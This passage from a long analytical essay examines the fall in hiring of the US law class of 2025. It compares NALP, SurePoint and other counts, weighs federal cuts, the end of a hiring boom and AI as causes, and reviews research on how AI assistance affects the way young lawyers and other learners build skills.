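| Judges (clerkships) | 3,253 | about −290 | −8.3% |
| Public interest groups | 2,945 | about −475 | −13.9% |
| Businesses | 2,180 | about −290 | −11.9% |
| Schools and universities | 445 | −39 | −8.1% |

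The federal government hired fewer new lawyers. It froze hiring in January 2025 and revoked nearly all the offers it had made through its honors programs, the usual way for top graduates to join a federal agency. Those programs hired 317 people from the class of 2024 and 50 from the class of 2025. The total number of federal jobs taken by new graduates, excluding clerkships, fell from 1,099 to 692. In Washington, where federal agencies and big firms both hire heavily, graduates took 13.2% fewer jobs.

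Law firm hiring shrank less than the graduating class did, so 60.9% of employed graduates went to law firms, the highest share since 1990. But Gray, NALP's executive director, points out that law firm hiring has rarely fallen this much, and names 2010 and 2015 as the earlier cases.

Firms with more than 500 lawyers accounted for more than half of the decline in law firm hiring. They hired 6,588 graduates, about 540 fewer than the year before. This was their first decrease since the class of 2014, when they hired just over 3,950, so they still hire two-thirds more graduates than they did then. All other firms together hired about 3% fewer graduates, though those with 101 to 250 lawyers hired seven more.

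A shortage of graduates probably doesn't explain why the largest firms hired fewer of them than in 2024. These firms typically pay new lawyers $225,000 a year, more than twice the median for the whole class, and have far more applicants than openings.

### Why another count shows no fall

SurePoint, which sells software and data to law firms, found no such drop. Its *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) counts the associates who joined the 200 American firms with the highest revenue. The last column below is the entry-level share of all associates hired that year.

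| Year | Entry-level hires | Lateral hires | Entry-level share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 | 47% |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 | 46% |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 | 54% |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 | 51% |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 | 49% |

The organizations disagree partly because they count different firms. NALP groups firms by their number of lawyers, so a firm with 400 lawyers and very high fees can be among SurePoint's 200 but not in NALP's top group. Mergers can also move a firm between NALP's size groups from one year to the next.

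The two organizations also count different people. NALP follows one graduating class and records each person's job the following March. If someone graduated in 2024, clerked for a judge and joined a firm in late 2025, NALP counts them as a clerk and never as a law firm hire, while SurePoint may count them as an entry-level hire in 2025. More than 3,000 graduates start clerkships every year, so a few hundred more people joining firms from clerkships would be enough to hide a fall of 540.

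A third count lies between the other two. The NALP Foundation (2026), a research body, collected figures from 141 firms in the United States and Canada, which hired 3,039 entry-level associates and 3,296 laterals in 2025. In 2024, participating firms hired 6,092 associates, more than half of them entry-level. Entry-level hires therefore fell from at least 3,047, though possibly by very little. The participating firms may have changed between the two years.

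The largest firms therefore took on between 0% and 7.5% fewer new lawyers in 2025. A small fall seems most likely to me, since two of the three counts show one.

### Beginners' share of hiring

Firm Prospects, another legal data company, instead measured the share of associate hiring that goes to law students. Above the Law reports that that share fell from 43.8% in 2021 to 37.5% in 2025. In SurePoint's table, beginners' share rose slightly over the same years, from 47% to 49%.

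The definitions probably explain much of this. Firm Prospects counts former clerks and government lawyers as experienced hires, along with laterals. Hiring someone straight from a first clerkship therefore lowers Firm Prospects' student share, although most people would call that person a beginner.

Students' share of hires can also fall without firms hiring fewer students. If a firm hires 40 students and 60 experienced lawyers one year, and 40 students and 80 experienced lawyers the next, the students' share drops from 40% to 33%. The starting year matters too, because firms were recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and hired unusually large classes. SurePoint's entry-level count is 20% lower than it was that year, but nearly all of the drop came in 2022, and the count has barely changed since.

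Firm Prospects' data on law schools may be more worrying for ordinary graduates. The data appear to show, for each group of schools, the share of law firm recruits who went to firms with at least 500 lawyers. Between 2021 and 2025, that share fell by 2.6 percentage points for the top fourteen schools and from 52.6% to 36% for schools ranked 101 to 200. This fits the remark Genova attributes to Roberts, that there will always be a place for the best and brightest.

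Over a longer period, though, the biggest firms have come to rely less on elite schools. SurePoint found that the top fourteen law schools supplied 47% of entry-level hires at its 200 firms in 2015 and 33% in 2025. Both findings could be true if firms recruited more widely as they grew and have recently started to pull back.

Firms are still adding associates overall. The 141 firms in the NALP Foundation's count hired 6,335 associates in 2025 and lost 4,442, a net gain of 1,893. This is consistent with the rise in associates' billed hours. If these firms hired fewer beginners, they did so while their total number of associates was growing.

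### What summer jobs predict

Summer associate numbers are an early indicator of how many beginners large firms will hire. Firms offered permanent jobs to 97% of their 2025 summer associates, and 89.4% of those students accepted, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). Most of these students graduated in 2026, so NALP would normally publish their class's employment results in summer 2027.

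The average office had ten second-year students as summer associates in 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025, the lowest number since the pandemic summer of 2020. Summer classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012, according to Leipold's *NALP*, an article for LSAC.

The 2024 decline in summer associates was a good guide to later hiring. Offices had about a tenth fewer that year, and the largest firms then hired 7.5% fewer members of the class of 2025. If their hiring then fell by a tenth, it would go from 6,588 graduates to about 5,900 for the class of 2026. But NALP rounds its averages, so the drop from nine to eight summer associates per office could mean almost no change or a fall of up to about a fifth. The average also falls when firms open small offices, although Leipold reports that the total number of students in summer programs was the lowest since 2021.

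The decline may already have stopped. Firms made 0.4% more offers for summer 2026 than for the summer before, and students accepted 52% of them, up three percentage points, which implies that roughly 6% more students accepted. The median office made only four offers, a record low, so a smaller number of offices that made many offers may account for the increase.

The size of summer classes will become a less reliable guide to hiring if more firms copy Cooley, a large law firm. Cooley expects its 2027 summer program to be 30% to 40% smaller than its 2026 one, but it expects its 2028 intake of first-year associates to be at least as large as before. Bloomberg Government's *Cooley Dials Down Recruiting Pressure Cooker for Summer Program* (2026) reports that the firm will choose about half of that intake early, then recruit more students after their first year and fill the remaining places with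 students in their final year.

Firms have a good reason to wait. They made 85% of their offers for summer 2026 jobs before July 2025, when most of the students had just finished their first year, and those students won't start permanent jobs until 2027. Forecasts that far ahead can be badly wrong. When demand fell in 2022, Cooley laid off 78 lawyers and offered some incoming associates $100,000 to start a year late.

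However, Cooley's plan can't explain why summer classes shrank in 2025. Amy Mattock, who runs career services at Georgetown's law school, says firms have gone so long without hiring final-year students that the students need to be told such jobs exist. The smaller 2025 summer classes therefore probably mean fewer first-year associates in 2026.

Some firms in Israel are also planning cuts. Law graduates there must complete a traineeship to qualify, so the number of trainee posts measures beginners' hiring more directly than American summer programs do. *Because of AI* (Shafir, 2026), a December article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that half of the country's large firms expect to cut trainee hiring in the March round, reportedly because of AI. The cuts total dozens of posts, probably only a few at each firm, and the firms could still change their plans.

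### Starting pay

Starting pay gives little sign that firms have lost interest in the new lawyers they hire. The median starting salary for the class of 2025 rose 5.3% to a record $100,000. At law firms the median fell for a second year, from $160,000 to $155,000, but starting pay was flat or higher at firms of most sizes.

The median law firm salary can fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because it is what the person in the middle earns. If five graduates earn $84,000, $92,000, $135,000, $225,000 and $225,000, the median is $135,000. If one of the $225,000 jobs disappears, the median drops to $113,500, although the other four graduates earn the same as before. Something similar happened when the largest firms' share of law firm jobs fell from 34.2% to 33.2%.

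The rise in the overall median probably overstates the growth in pay a little, for the same reason. Many of the lost jobs were in government, where the median is $81,000, or at public interest groups, where it is $75,000, and removing low salaries pushes the overall median up. Pay did rise in both sectors, by 1.4% in government and 4.2% at public interest groups.

Few graduates earn close to the average of $128,412. Half of the reported salaries are between $60,000 and $100,000, and another 21.5% are $225,000. NALP estimates that the average is also about 5.5% too high, because NALP has salaries for 91% of jobs at the largest firms but only half of jobs at firms with ten or fewer lawyers.

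In June 2026 some large firms raised starting pay again, from $225,000 to $235,000. They would have little reason to do that if they could easily hire the graduates they wanted at the old salary. But large firms tend to match each other's salaries, so the raise is better evidence of competition for a few thousand top students than of demand for new lawyers in general.

### Bigger classes are on the way

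Much larger classes will soon be looking for jobs. About 76,840 people applied to American law schools for entry in 2025, 18% more than the year before and the most since 2011. Law schools admitted 65% of them, the lowest rate since 2006, according to *Latest Law School Data Shows 20-Year Low Acceptance Rate* (Alonso, 2026).

In fall 2025, 42,817 students started law school, up 7.9%, according to Loudon (2025), in *ABA releases 2025 law school enrollment and admissions data*. It was the largest entering class since 2012, and 80% of law schools took more students than the year before, according to LSAC's *The Composition of the First-Year Law School Class and Enrollment 2021-2025 Trends*. SurePoint puts the number of first-year students higher, at 49,783, up 11%. Its total is almost exactly 65% of the applicants, so it probably includes everyone admitted, whether or not they enrolled.

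The number of law school applicants is still rising. By 10 November 2026, 26,740 people had applied for entry in 2027, up 10.0% from the same date a year earlier and 37.2% from two years earlier, according to LSAC (2026). If the same share of the year's applicants had applied by that date as last year, the final total will be about 89,000, but it will be lower if people are applying earlier. Roberts gave his warning months before most of these people applied, and it doesn't seem to have put many people off applying.

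The number of law school places affects the job market more than the number of applicants does. The class of 2026 was the smallest to enter since 2017, so its employment rate may hold up even if large firms hired fewer of its members. About 39,700 students entered in the class of 2027, and another 42,817 started in 2025 and should graduate in 2028. Leipold expects the larger classes and weaker recruiting to measurably lower employment rates.

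Suppose 40,000 members of the class of 2028 graduate and NALP can trace all of them. To match the 92.8% rate, they would need about 37,100 jobs, 4,500 more than the class of 2025 took. Retirements could supply some of these jobs. Holloran Center's *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025* suggests that lawyers who started in the late 1970s and early 1980s are now leaving in large enough numbers to make room for new ones. But if the class of 2028 found only as many jobs as the class of 2025, its employment rate would be about 82%. Even with the 35,335 jobs graduates took in 2024's much stronger market, it would be about 88%.

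## Is AI the cause of the fall in hiring?

AI probably had little to do with the fall in hiring for the class of 2025. Large firms chose most of their hires from that class in the summer of 2023, when firms were only starting to try legal AI tools. About two-fifths of the lost jobs were in government and public interest groups, which had other reasons to cut back. AI is more likely to affect the students firms are choosing now, but their employment results won't be out until 2029 at the earliest.

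Gray and Taylor leave open whether the fall in hiring is a temporary correction after several extraordinary years or the start of a lasting change that generative AI is at least partly driving.

### Federal cuts

Government employers and public interest groups account for 42% of the drop in jobs, though they hire only about a fifth of the graduates who find work. The smaller graduating class could explain around half of their decline, since both sectors shrank about twice as fast as the class.

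Federal policy probably explains most of the rest. The Trump administration froze federal hiring and ended direct contracts with hundreds of non-governmental organizations. According to Gray and Taylor, many public interest employers then hired fewer people or closed. The number of graduates going into public interest work had not fallen since 2016.

These cuts can't explain why the largest law firms hired about 540 fewer graduates. Students who lost federal offers in January 2025 had to look elsewhere, so if anything, firms had more applicants.

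### The end of the hiring boom

After the pandemic, law firms competed hard for graduates. The median starting salary at firms rose from $131,500 for the class of 2021 to $165,000 for the class of 2023, and the class of 2024 took a record 20,810 law firm jobs. The class of 2025 looks worse partly because it follows that record year.

The timing fits a correction in hiring. Demand for legal work fell in 2022, which left some firms with more associates than they needed. In 2023 they recruited fewer students for the following summer, and in 2025 they had fewer new associates.

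A correction is a weaker explanation for why entry-level hiring at the 200 highest-earning firms has stayed flat since 2022 while their revenue has grown. Artificial Lawyer calls this counterintuitive, because more business should require more beginners. It suggests that AI may now be contributing, but acknowledges that the trend began before firms used AI widely.

Rising rates are a simpler explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) reports that demand at more than 200 firms grew only 1.9% in the first nine months of 2025, while their rates rose 9.6% and their revenue 11.3%. Most of the extra revenue came from charging more per hour, which doesn't require more associates.

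Gray and Taylor recall two earlier declines of this kind, one in 2010 after the financial crisis and one in 2015, when firms changed their hiring in response to new technology and competition from other providers of legal services. If AI is to blame now, 2015 is the closer parallel. But the largest firms didn't hire fewer graduates that year, so smaller firms must have accounted for the decline. Neither decline was permanent, as the record for the class of 2024 shows.

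Gray and Taylor also see a possible sign of lasting change in jobs with businesses, whose share of graduates' jobs was the smallest in 35 years. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, because only about a third of those jobs require a law license and graduates usually prefer to work as lawyers when they can. Business had also dropped from its usual second place among employers by the class of 2019, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

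### Hiring experienced lawyers instead

In 2025 the 200 highest-earning firms hired 11.7% more lateral associates than the year before, according to SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026). ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says* reports that at the 4,000 firms tracked by Firm Prospects, 49% of associates hired in 2025 came from other firms and 38% came straight from law school, down from 46% in the previous two years.

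AI could be the reason firms prefer experienced lawyers. If software does the statute reviews, a firm has more use for someone who can check them and advise the client. But even before AI, firms had reasons to prefer lateral hires, such as being able to charge clients more for their work.

SurePoint's earlier counts suggest that the older reasons are enough to explain the fall in hiring. Its firms also hired more laterals than beginners in 2021 and 2022, before they started trying legal AI tools. A firm with more work than it can handle needs people who can start right away, but a student it recruits today won't be an associate for two years.

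### When firms chose the class of 2025

Large firms recruit mainly through summer programs, so they decide how many new lawyers they want long before those lawyers start. Law Journal Newsletters describes firms preparing to recruit students for summer 2026 and working out how many first-year associates they would need in fall 2027. They had to guess how much they would be using AI by then.

The class of 2025 did its main summer programs in 2024, and firms filled those programs in 2023. Firms made 52% of the year's offers in August, according to ABA Journal's *On-campus recruiting for summer associates falls in popularity*. GPT-4 had come out five months earlier, and firms had only begun testing legal tools such as Harvey and CoCounsel that year.

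| Graduating class | Main summer program | Busiest month for offers | Employment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | August 2023 | 2026 |
| 2026 | 2025 | July 2024 | 2027 |
| 2027 | 2026 | May 2025 | 2028 |
| 2028 | 2027 | Probably spring 2026 | 2029 |
| 2029 | 2028 | Probably spring 2027 | 2030 |

Few firms in 2023 seem to have expected AI to take over junior work by 2025, so that expectation probably doesn't explain why they cut back that year. Even in late 2024, 91% of the large firms in Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting's annual survey didn't expect AI to change their leverage by 2026, according to Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*.

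Firms had a second chance to cut back at the end of the summer. If they had concluded during 2024 that AI meant they had recruited too many students, they could have refused some of them permanent jobs. Instead they made offers to 97% of their summer associates.

This argument applies only to large firms. Small firms often hire graduates much closer to their start dates, so AI could have influenced some of their decisions about the class of 2025. But firms with 500 lawyers or fewer hired only about 3% fewer graduates from a class that was 7% smaller, which leaves little decline to attribute to AI.

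### Could earlier recruiting be the cause?

Recruiting students sooner could by itself reduce hiring. A firm that has seen only a semester or two of a student's grades, and can't predict its workload two years ahead, might make fewer offers and fill any gaps later by hiring experienced lawyers.

However, most of the shift to earlier recruiting came too late to affect the class of 2025. In 2023 firms made 45% of their offers before August. The share rose to 78% in 2024, according to NALP, and in 2025 firms made 85% of their offers before July. Earlier recruiting is therefore a better explanation for any fall in hiring from the classes of 2026 and 2027.

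Some firms now start recruiting in the first semester of law school, according to a joint report by LSAC and NALP. NALP also found that 10% of offices that hire first-year students for the summer made at least one offer in 2025 that covered both the first and second summers, and that most of those offices added a bonus or other incentive to return for the second summer.

The classes of 2028 and 2029 are therefore the first that firms are choosing with knowledge of AI similar to today's. If recruiting in 2026 followed the previous year's pattern, firms made most of their offers to the class of 2028 between April and June, soon after Roberts spoke at Rice. The class of 2029 started law school that fall.

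On its usual schedule, NALP should publish results for the class of 2028 around August 2029, and for the class of 2029 a year later. Its next recruiting report, probably in January 2027, should offer an early clue because it should cover the offers firms made in 2026. If those offers fell sharply while firms stayed busy, AI would become a much more plausible cause.

When the results come out, the number of jobs at large firms will be more useful than the employment rate, which could fall simply because more people are graduating.

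### What firms plan to do

The Citi and Hildebrandt report of December 2025 is the best evidence that firms expect AI to change their hiring. It draws partly on an annual survey of 195 American and British firms. Law360 Pulse reports that 86% of large firms planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes. The Citi and Hildebrandt report concludes that associates will become more senior on average, a change "likely driven by the adoption of generative AI."

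The two percentages don't establish that conclusion. A firm that isn't planning a larger first-year class may be planning one of the same size. It could also have more associates overall by hiring laterals or keeping more of its current ones, and it might do either without AI.

The change in firms' expectations over one year is more persuasive. In late 2024, at most 9% of firms expected AI to change their leverage within about two years, but a year later a quarter did. The share expecting a change within about a decade rose from 43% to 63%.

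These are only plans and predictions. Law firms and their advisers can misjudge even the near future. Thomson Reuters, for example, wrongly forecast that demand would be shrinking by the middle of 2026. Half of Israel's large firms expect to cut trainee posts because of AI, but they could change their minds.

Other leaders say AI is not yet the reason. In June 2026 the National Law Journal ran an article headlined "There Are Fewer First-Year Associates—But Don't Blame AI (Yet)." Seyfarth's chair, Lorie Almon, told the paper, "We will always keep hiring junior attorneys" (Seyfarth, *Law.com Quotes Lorie Almon on AI's Emerging Impact on Associate Hiring*, 2026), because the firm will need future partners. But the firm could meet that need with far fewer beginners, and a firm that wants to attract good students has good reason to reassure them.

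### Job cuts that firms blame on AI

Clifford Chance, one of the largest international law firms, announced job cuts in 2025 and cited its growing use of AI. Axios, citing the Financial Times, doesn't specify whether the jobs belonged to lawyers or support staff. The difference matters because large firms employ many people in finance, technology and administration, and cuts to those jobs would show nothing about the demand for associates.

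A company also has a motive to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better than admitting to high costs or weak sales. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, warned in June 2026 that AI is sometimes a pretext for layoffs made for other reasons. Even if Clifford Chance's explanation is accurate, one firm's announcement can't explain a change across hundreds of firms.

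### Young workers across the economy

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for AI's effect on beginners in many occupations. They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could take on, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

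By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would have been 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, but there were only 89:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

That is a gap of 19%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment held up. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost or left their jobs. Starting salaries didn't fall noticeably. This looks a lot like the pattern at large law firms, where entry-level hiring has weakened while pay and the total number of associates have risen.

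Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people tend to hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they tend to work through a task with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was more common, and a statute review is the kind of task a partner would hand over to AI.

### Do the results apply to lawyers?

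New American lawyers are mostly too old to be in the age group with the 19% gap. Someone who finishes college at 22 and spends three years in law school graduates at 25, and many graduates are older. The results for people aged 26 to 30 are therefore more relevant to them.

Lawyers are in the second most exposed of the five groups. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less (or more) employment grew in that group than in the least exposed one. The last column also adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree.

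| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −6.5 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −6.6 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.5 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.6 |

The gap for people aged 26 to 30 is less than half the gap for the youngest workers. After the adjustment for education, none of the figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjustment is reasonable for lawyers, since a fair comparison would be with other jobs that require a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that it might hide some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in school.

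The main result fits paralegals better than it fits lawyers. Paralegals and legal secretaries are in the most exposed group, and people can become paralegals in their early twenties. But the study's charts of employment in single occupations cover jobs such as software development and customer service, not legal work, so even for paralegals we have only the average for a large group of occupations.

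### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Jobs with high AI exposure differ from other jobs in many ways, and they were already following a different trend before ChatGPT. They boomed during the pandemic, then declined relative to other jobs. The most exposed jobs for young workers have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

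Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that an earlier version of the study mistook other economic changes for an early sign of AI's effect. One such change is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects industries that produce goods, though, so it may work poorly for office jobs. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

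Remote work is harder to separate from AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and notes that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. Employers might be avoiding beginners because training them remotely is difficult. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15.

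The ADP records also show a larger gap than national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind their employment in the least exposed jobs by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree much more closely on professional, information and financial services, which include law firms. Both show a gap of more than 20 points there, so the ADP figure may be the better guide to white-collar work in general.

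### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI could more easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

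Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. Fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, which could explain part of the fall in hiring, because firms that lose fewer employees have fewer vacancies to fill.

The French age range fits new lawyers better than the American one, but the figures probably leave out most of them. Young lawyers in French firms usually work as self-employed associates, so they don't have the permanent employment contracts that the researchers counted.

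The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would if employers had become cautious for other reasons. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds few signs of a large effect, but some hints that certain people are having more trouble finding work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

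The main results of these studies combine many occupations, so they don't show how AI has affected the hiring of lawyers or paralegals. A better test would compare law firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it late, and count the beginners each group hired. Even that comparison could mislead, because the early adopters may have been the fastest-growing firms.

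## How will young lawyers learn the trade?

Young lawyers have mostly learned by doing routine work that clients paid for. If AI takes over that work, firms will need another way to pay for training, and beginners another way to practice. Experiments suggest that people often learn well when AI explains things and badly when it does the work for them. But no published experiment on law students seems to have followed them for more than about a month, so nobody knows what years of working with AI would do to a lawyer's judgment.

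### The apprenticeship bargain

New associates usually can't afford to pay a firm for training, and a promise to pay later would be hard to enforce, so they give the firm their work in exchange. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Northwestern University economist Luis Rayo describes how a master trains an apprentice, who in return works for a while for less than the work is worth. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics writes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which more than covers the salary and keeps the associate at the firm long enough to become an expert.

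The associate in the earlier pricing example cost $450,000 a year and brought in $600 an hour, so the firm broke even at 750 billed hours. At 1,800 hours, it had $630,000 left to cover the time a partner spent explaining what was wrong with a memo. If AI cut the associate's billed hours to 600, the firm would lose $90,000 a year, before counting the partner's time.

A firm that wants senior lawyers in eight years might accept that loss if it knew the associate would stay. But the economist Gary Becker argued that firms hesitate to pay for skills useful to any employer, because a rival can hire the person afterward. After three years at that rate, the firm has put $270,000 into an associate whom a rival might hire away with a $50,000 raise. Ethics rules generally bar American law firms from using noncompete agreements to prevent this. Each firm would therefore rather hire someone another firm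 has trained, and large firms already hire slightly more experienced lawyers than beginners.

Guggenberger, the Houston law professor, told Axios that if AI automates the work that trains associates, "there's no real material anymore for them to train on." Even a firm willing to pay for training would still have to find or invent that material.

### When does training still pay?

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, built a mathematical model of the bargain. In the model, AI raises the floor, which is the least a beginner has to know to do better than AI does alone. It can also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained lawyer can produce with AI's help. Garicano and Rayo compare the two with what they call the expertise leverage ratio (no relation to a firm's leverage):

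Expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained lawyer ÷ output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it not worth offering.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 units of value a year, and the partner keeps everything the associate produces during training. The associate can leave at any time, and values money a year away about 10% less than money now. If the partner teaches too fast, the associate will leave early and earn more elsewhere. To prevent that, the partner can let the associate's output rise by only about 10% a year, reaching 100 units at the end of training. Output therefore has to start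 at 61 units if training lasts five years, 37 if it lasts ten and 22 if it lasts fifteen.

Valued on the day training starts, the arrangement is worth this much to the partner:

Years of training × output at the start

That comes to 303 for five years, 368 for ten and 335 for fifteen. Ten years is the best choice, and its starting output is 100 ÷ e, or about 37.

If AI can replace only beginners who produce less than 37, the partner loses nothing, because training starts at 37 anyway. If AI can replace more capable beginners, the associate has to know more from the first day, so the partner has less knowledge to exchange for the associate's work.

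| Output of a beginner who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 67 | 1.50 | 4.1 | 270 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |

The bargain can still work if AI also raises the ceiling. If the floor were 67 but AI doubled a fully trained lawyer's output to 200, the ratio of ceiling to floor would be 3. Training would again last ten years and would be worth 736, twice its value before AI.

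The ten years in this example follow from the 10% and aren't a forecast for law firms, which also pay their associates well during training. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for lawyers. AI that reviews statutes clearly raises the floor, but it raises the ceiling only if senior lawyers spend the time they save on work clients value more.

The model also covers only one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the whole economy, where technology also changes which experts novices learn from and therefore how much expertise the next generation has.

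If the ratio falls too low, someone else has to pay for the training. Associates could accept lower pay for several years after training. Firms could share the cost, or governments could subsidize it, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wage costs for certified programs. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the floor. That would help firms but leave more of the cost with students, who already pay for three years of law school.

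### Experiments with law students

Claudia Ray, a Kirkland & Ellis partner and member of the American Bar Association's AI task force, has asked whether reliance on AI will produce "a generation of new lawyers who are simply worse at their jobs." Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* quotes the question from the task force's report.

The 2026 Minnesota trial, in which AI greatly improved students' summaries of the law, mainly tested this fear. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the steps. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo on an unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions that stay with personal property when it changes hands. Half of them used AI. Then, without AI, all the students answered six multiple-choice questions with the sources closed, and spent up to an hour applying the law to a client's problem.

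The students who had used AI did no worse than the others on the questions once they could no longer use it, and they did better on the client's problem. The researchers had predicted that they would do worse. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI helped the students understand the law in the first place. Their advantage disappears when the researchers adjust for the quality of the first memo.

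But students could consult their first memos while working on the client's problem, and the AI group's memos were better, so that group may simply have had better notes. The closed-book questions are a better test of what the students had learned. On those, AI did no harm but doesn't seem to have helped.

A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students reading on their own. One of the researchers replied that the sources totaled only 12 pages and that those students finished in 69 minutes on average. The researcher accepted a different criticism, that the trial was unusually structured. Partners don't normally give associates the right sources and divide the job into steps, and this structure may have kept students from relying too much on AI.

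Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year students because nobody has data on how it affects skills that take years to develop.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Autor and colleagues of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers later did better work without the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a good draft was good, in which case AI may teach experienced lawyers more than it teaches the beginners who most need to learn.

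### Other skilled work

The clearest evidence of harm comes from software. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on finding and diagnosing errors, which is probably the part of programming most like checking an AI's statute review. The assistant group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

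How developers used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people relied on AI to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, they asked about concepts or had AI explain its code, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Only 26 people used AI, so each average covers a handful of developers, and those most eager to learn may have chosen the higher-scoring patterns.

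Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall result in a study of 211 undergraduates. The students spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Those who had been allowed to use AI averaged about 63.5% on a test taken without it right afterward, compared with 56.3% for the rest. A week later the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%. Students who mostly had AI explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost theirs, but here too the students chose how to use it.

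Shen and Tamkin told the developers to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes gave all the students the same amount of time and told them that their performance would affect their pay, so the students could use the time AI saved them to read. An associate with a deadline is more like the developers. When AI shortens a statute review, the associate spends less time reading statutes. Contractor and Reyes held study time fixed, so their experiment can't measure that loss.

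Better work done with AI is also weak evidence of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew.

Experiments on simpler tasks mostly suggest that AI assistance harms learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) had 354 people solve fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the next problems and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone. Their scores with AI had overstated their ability. A partner who sees only an associate's AI-assisted memos could easily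 overestimate the associate in the same way.

### AI as a teacher

Optimists can reply that the old apprenticeship often taught badly. Partners are busy, and an associate who spends a week sorting documents may learn little after the first day. AI can explain a rule at any hour, as often as the associate asks.

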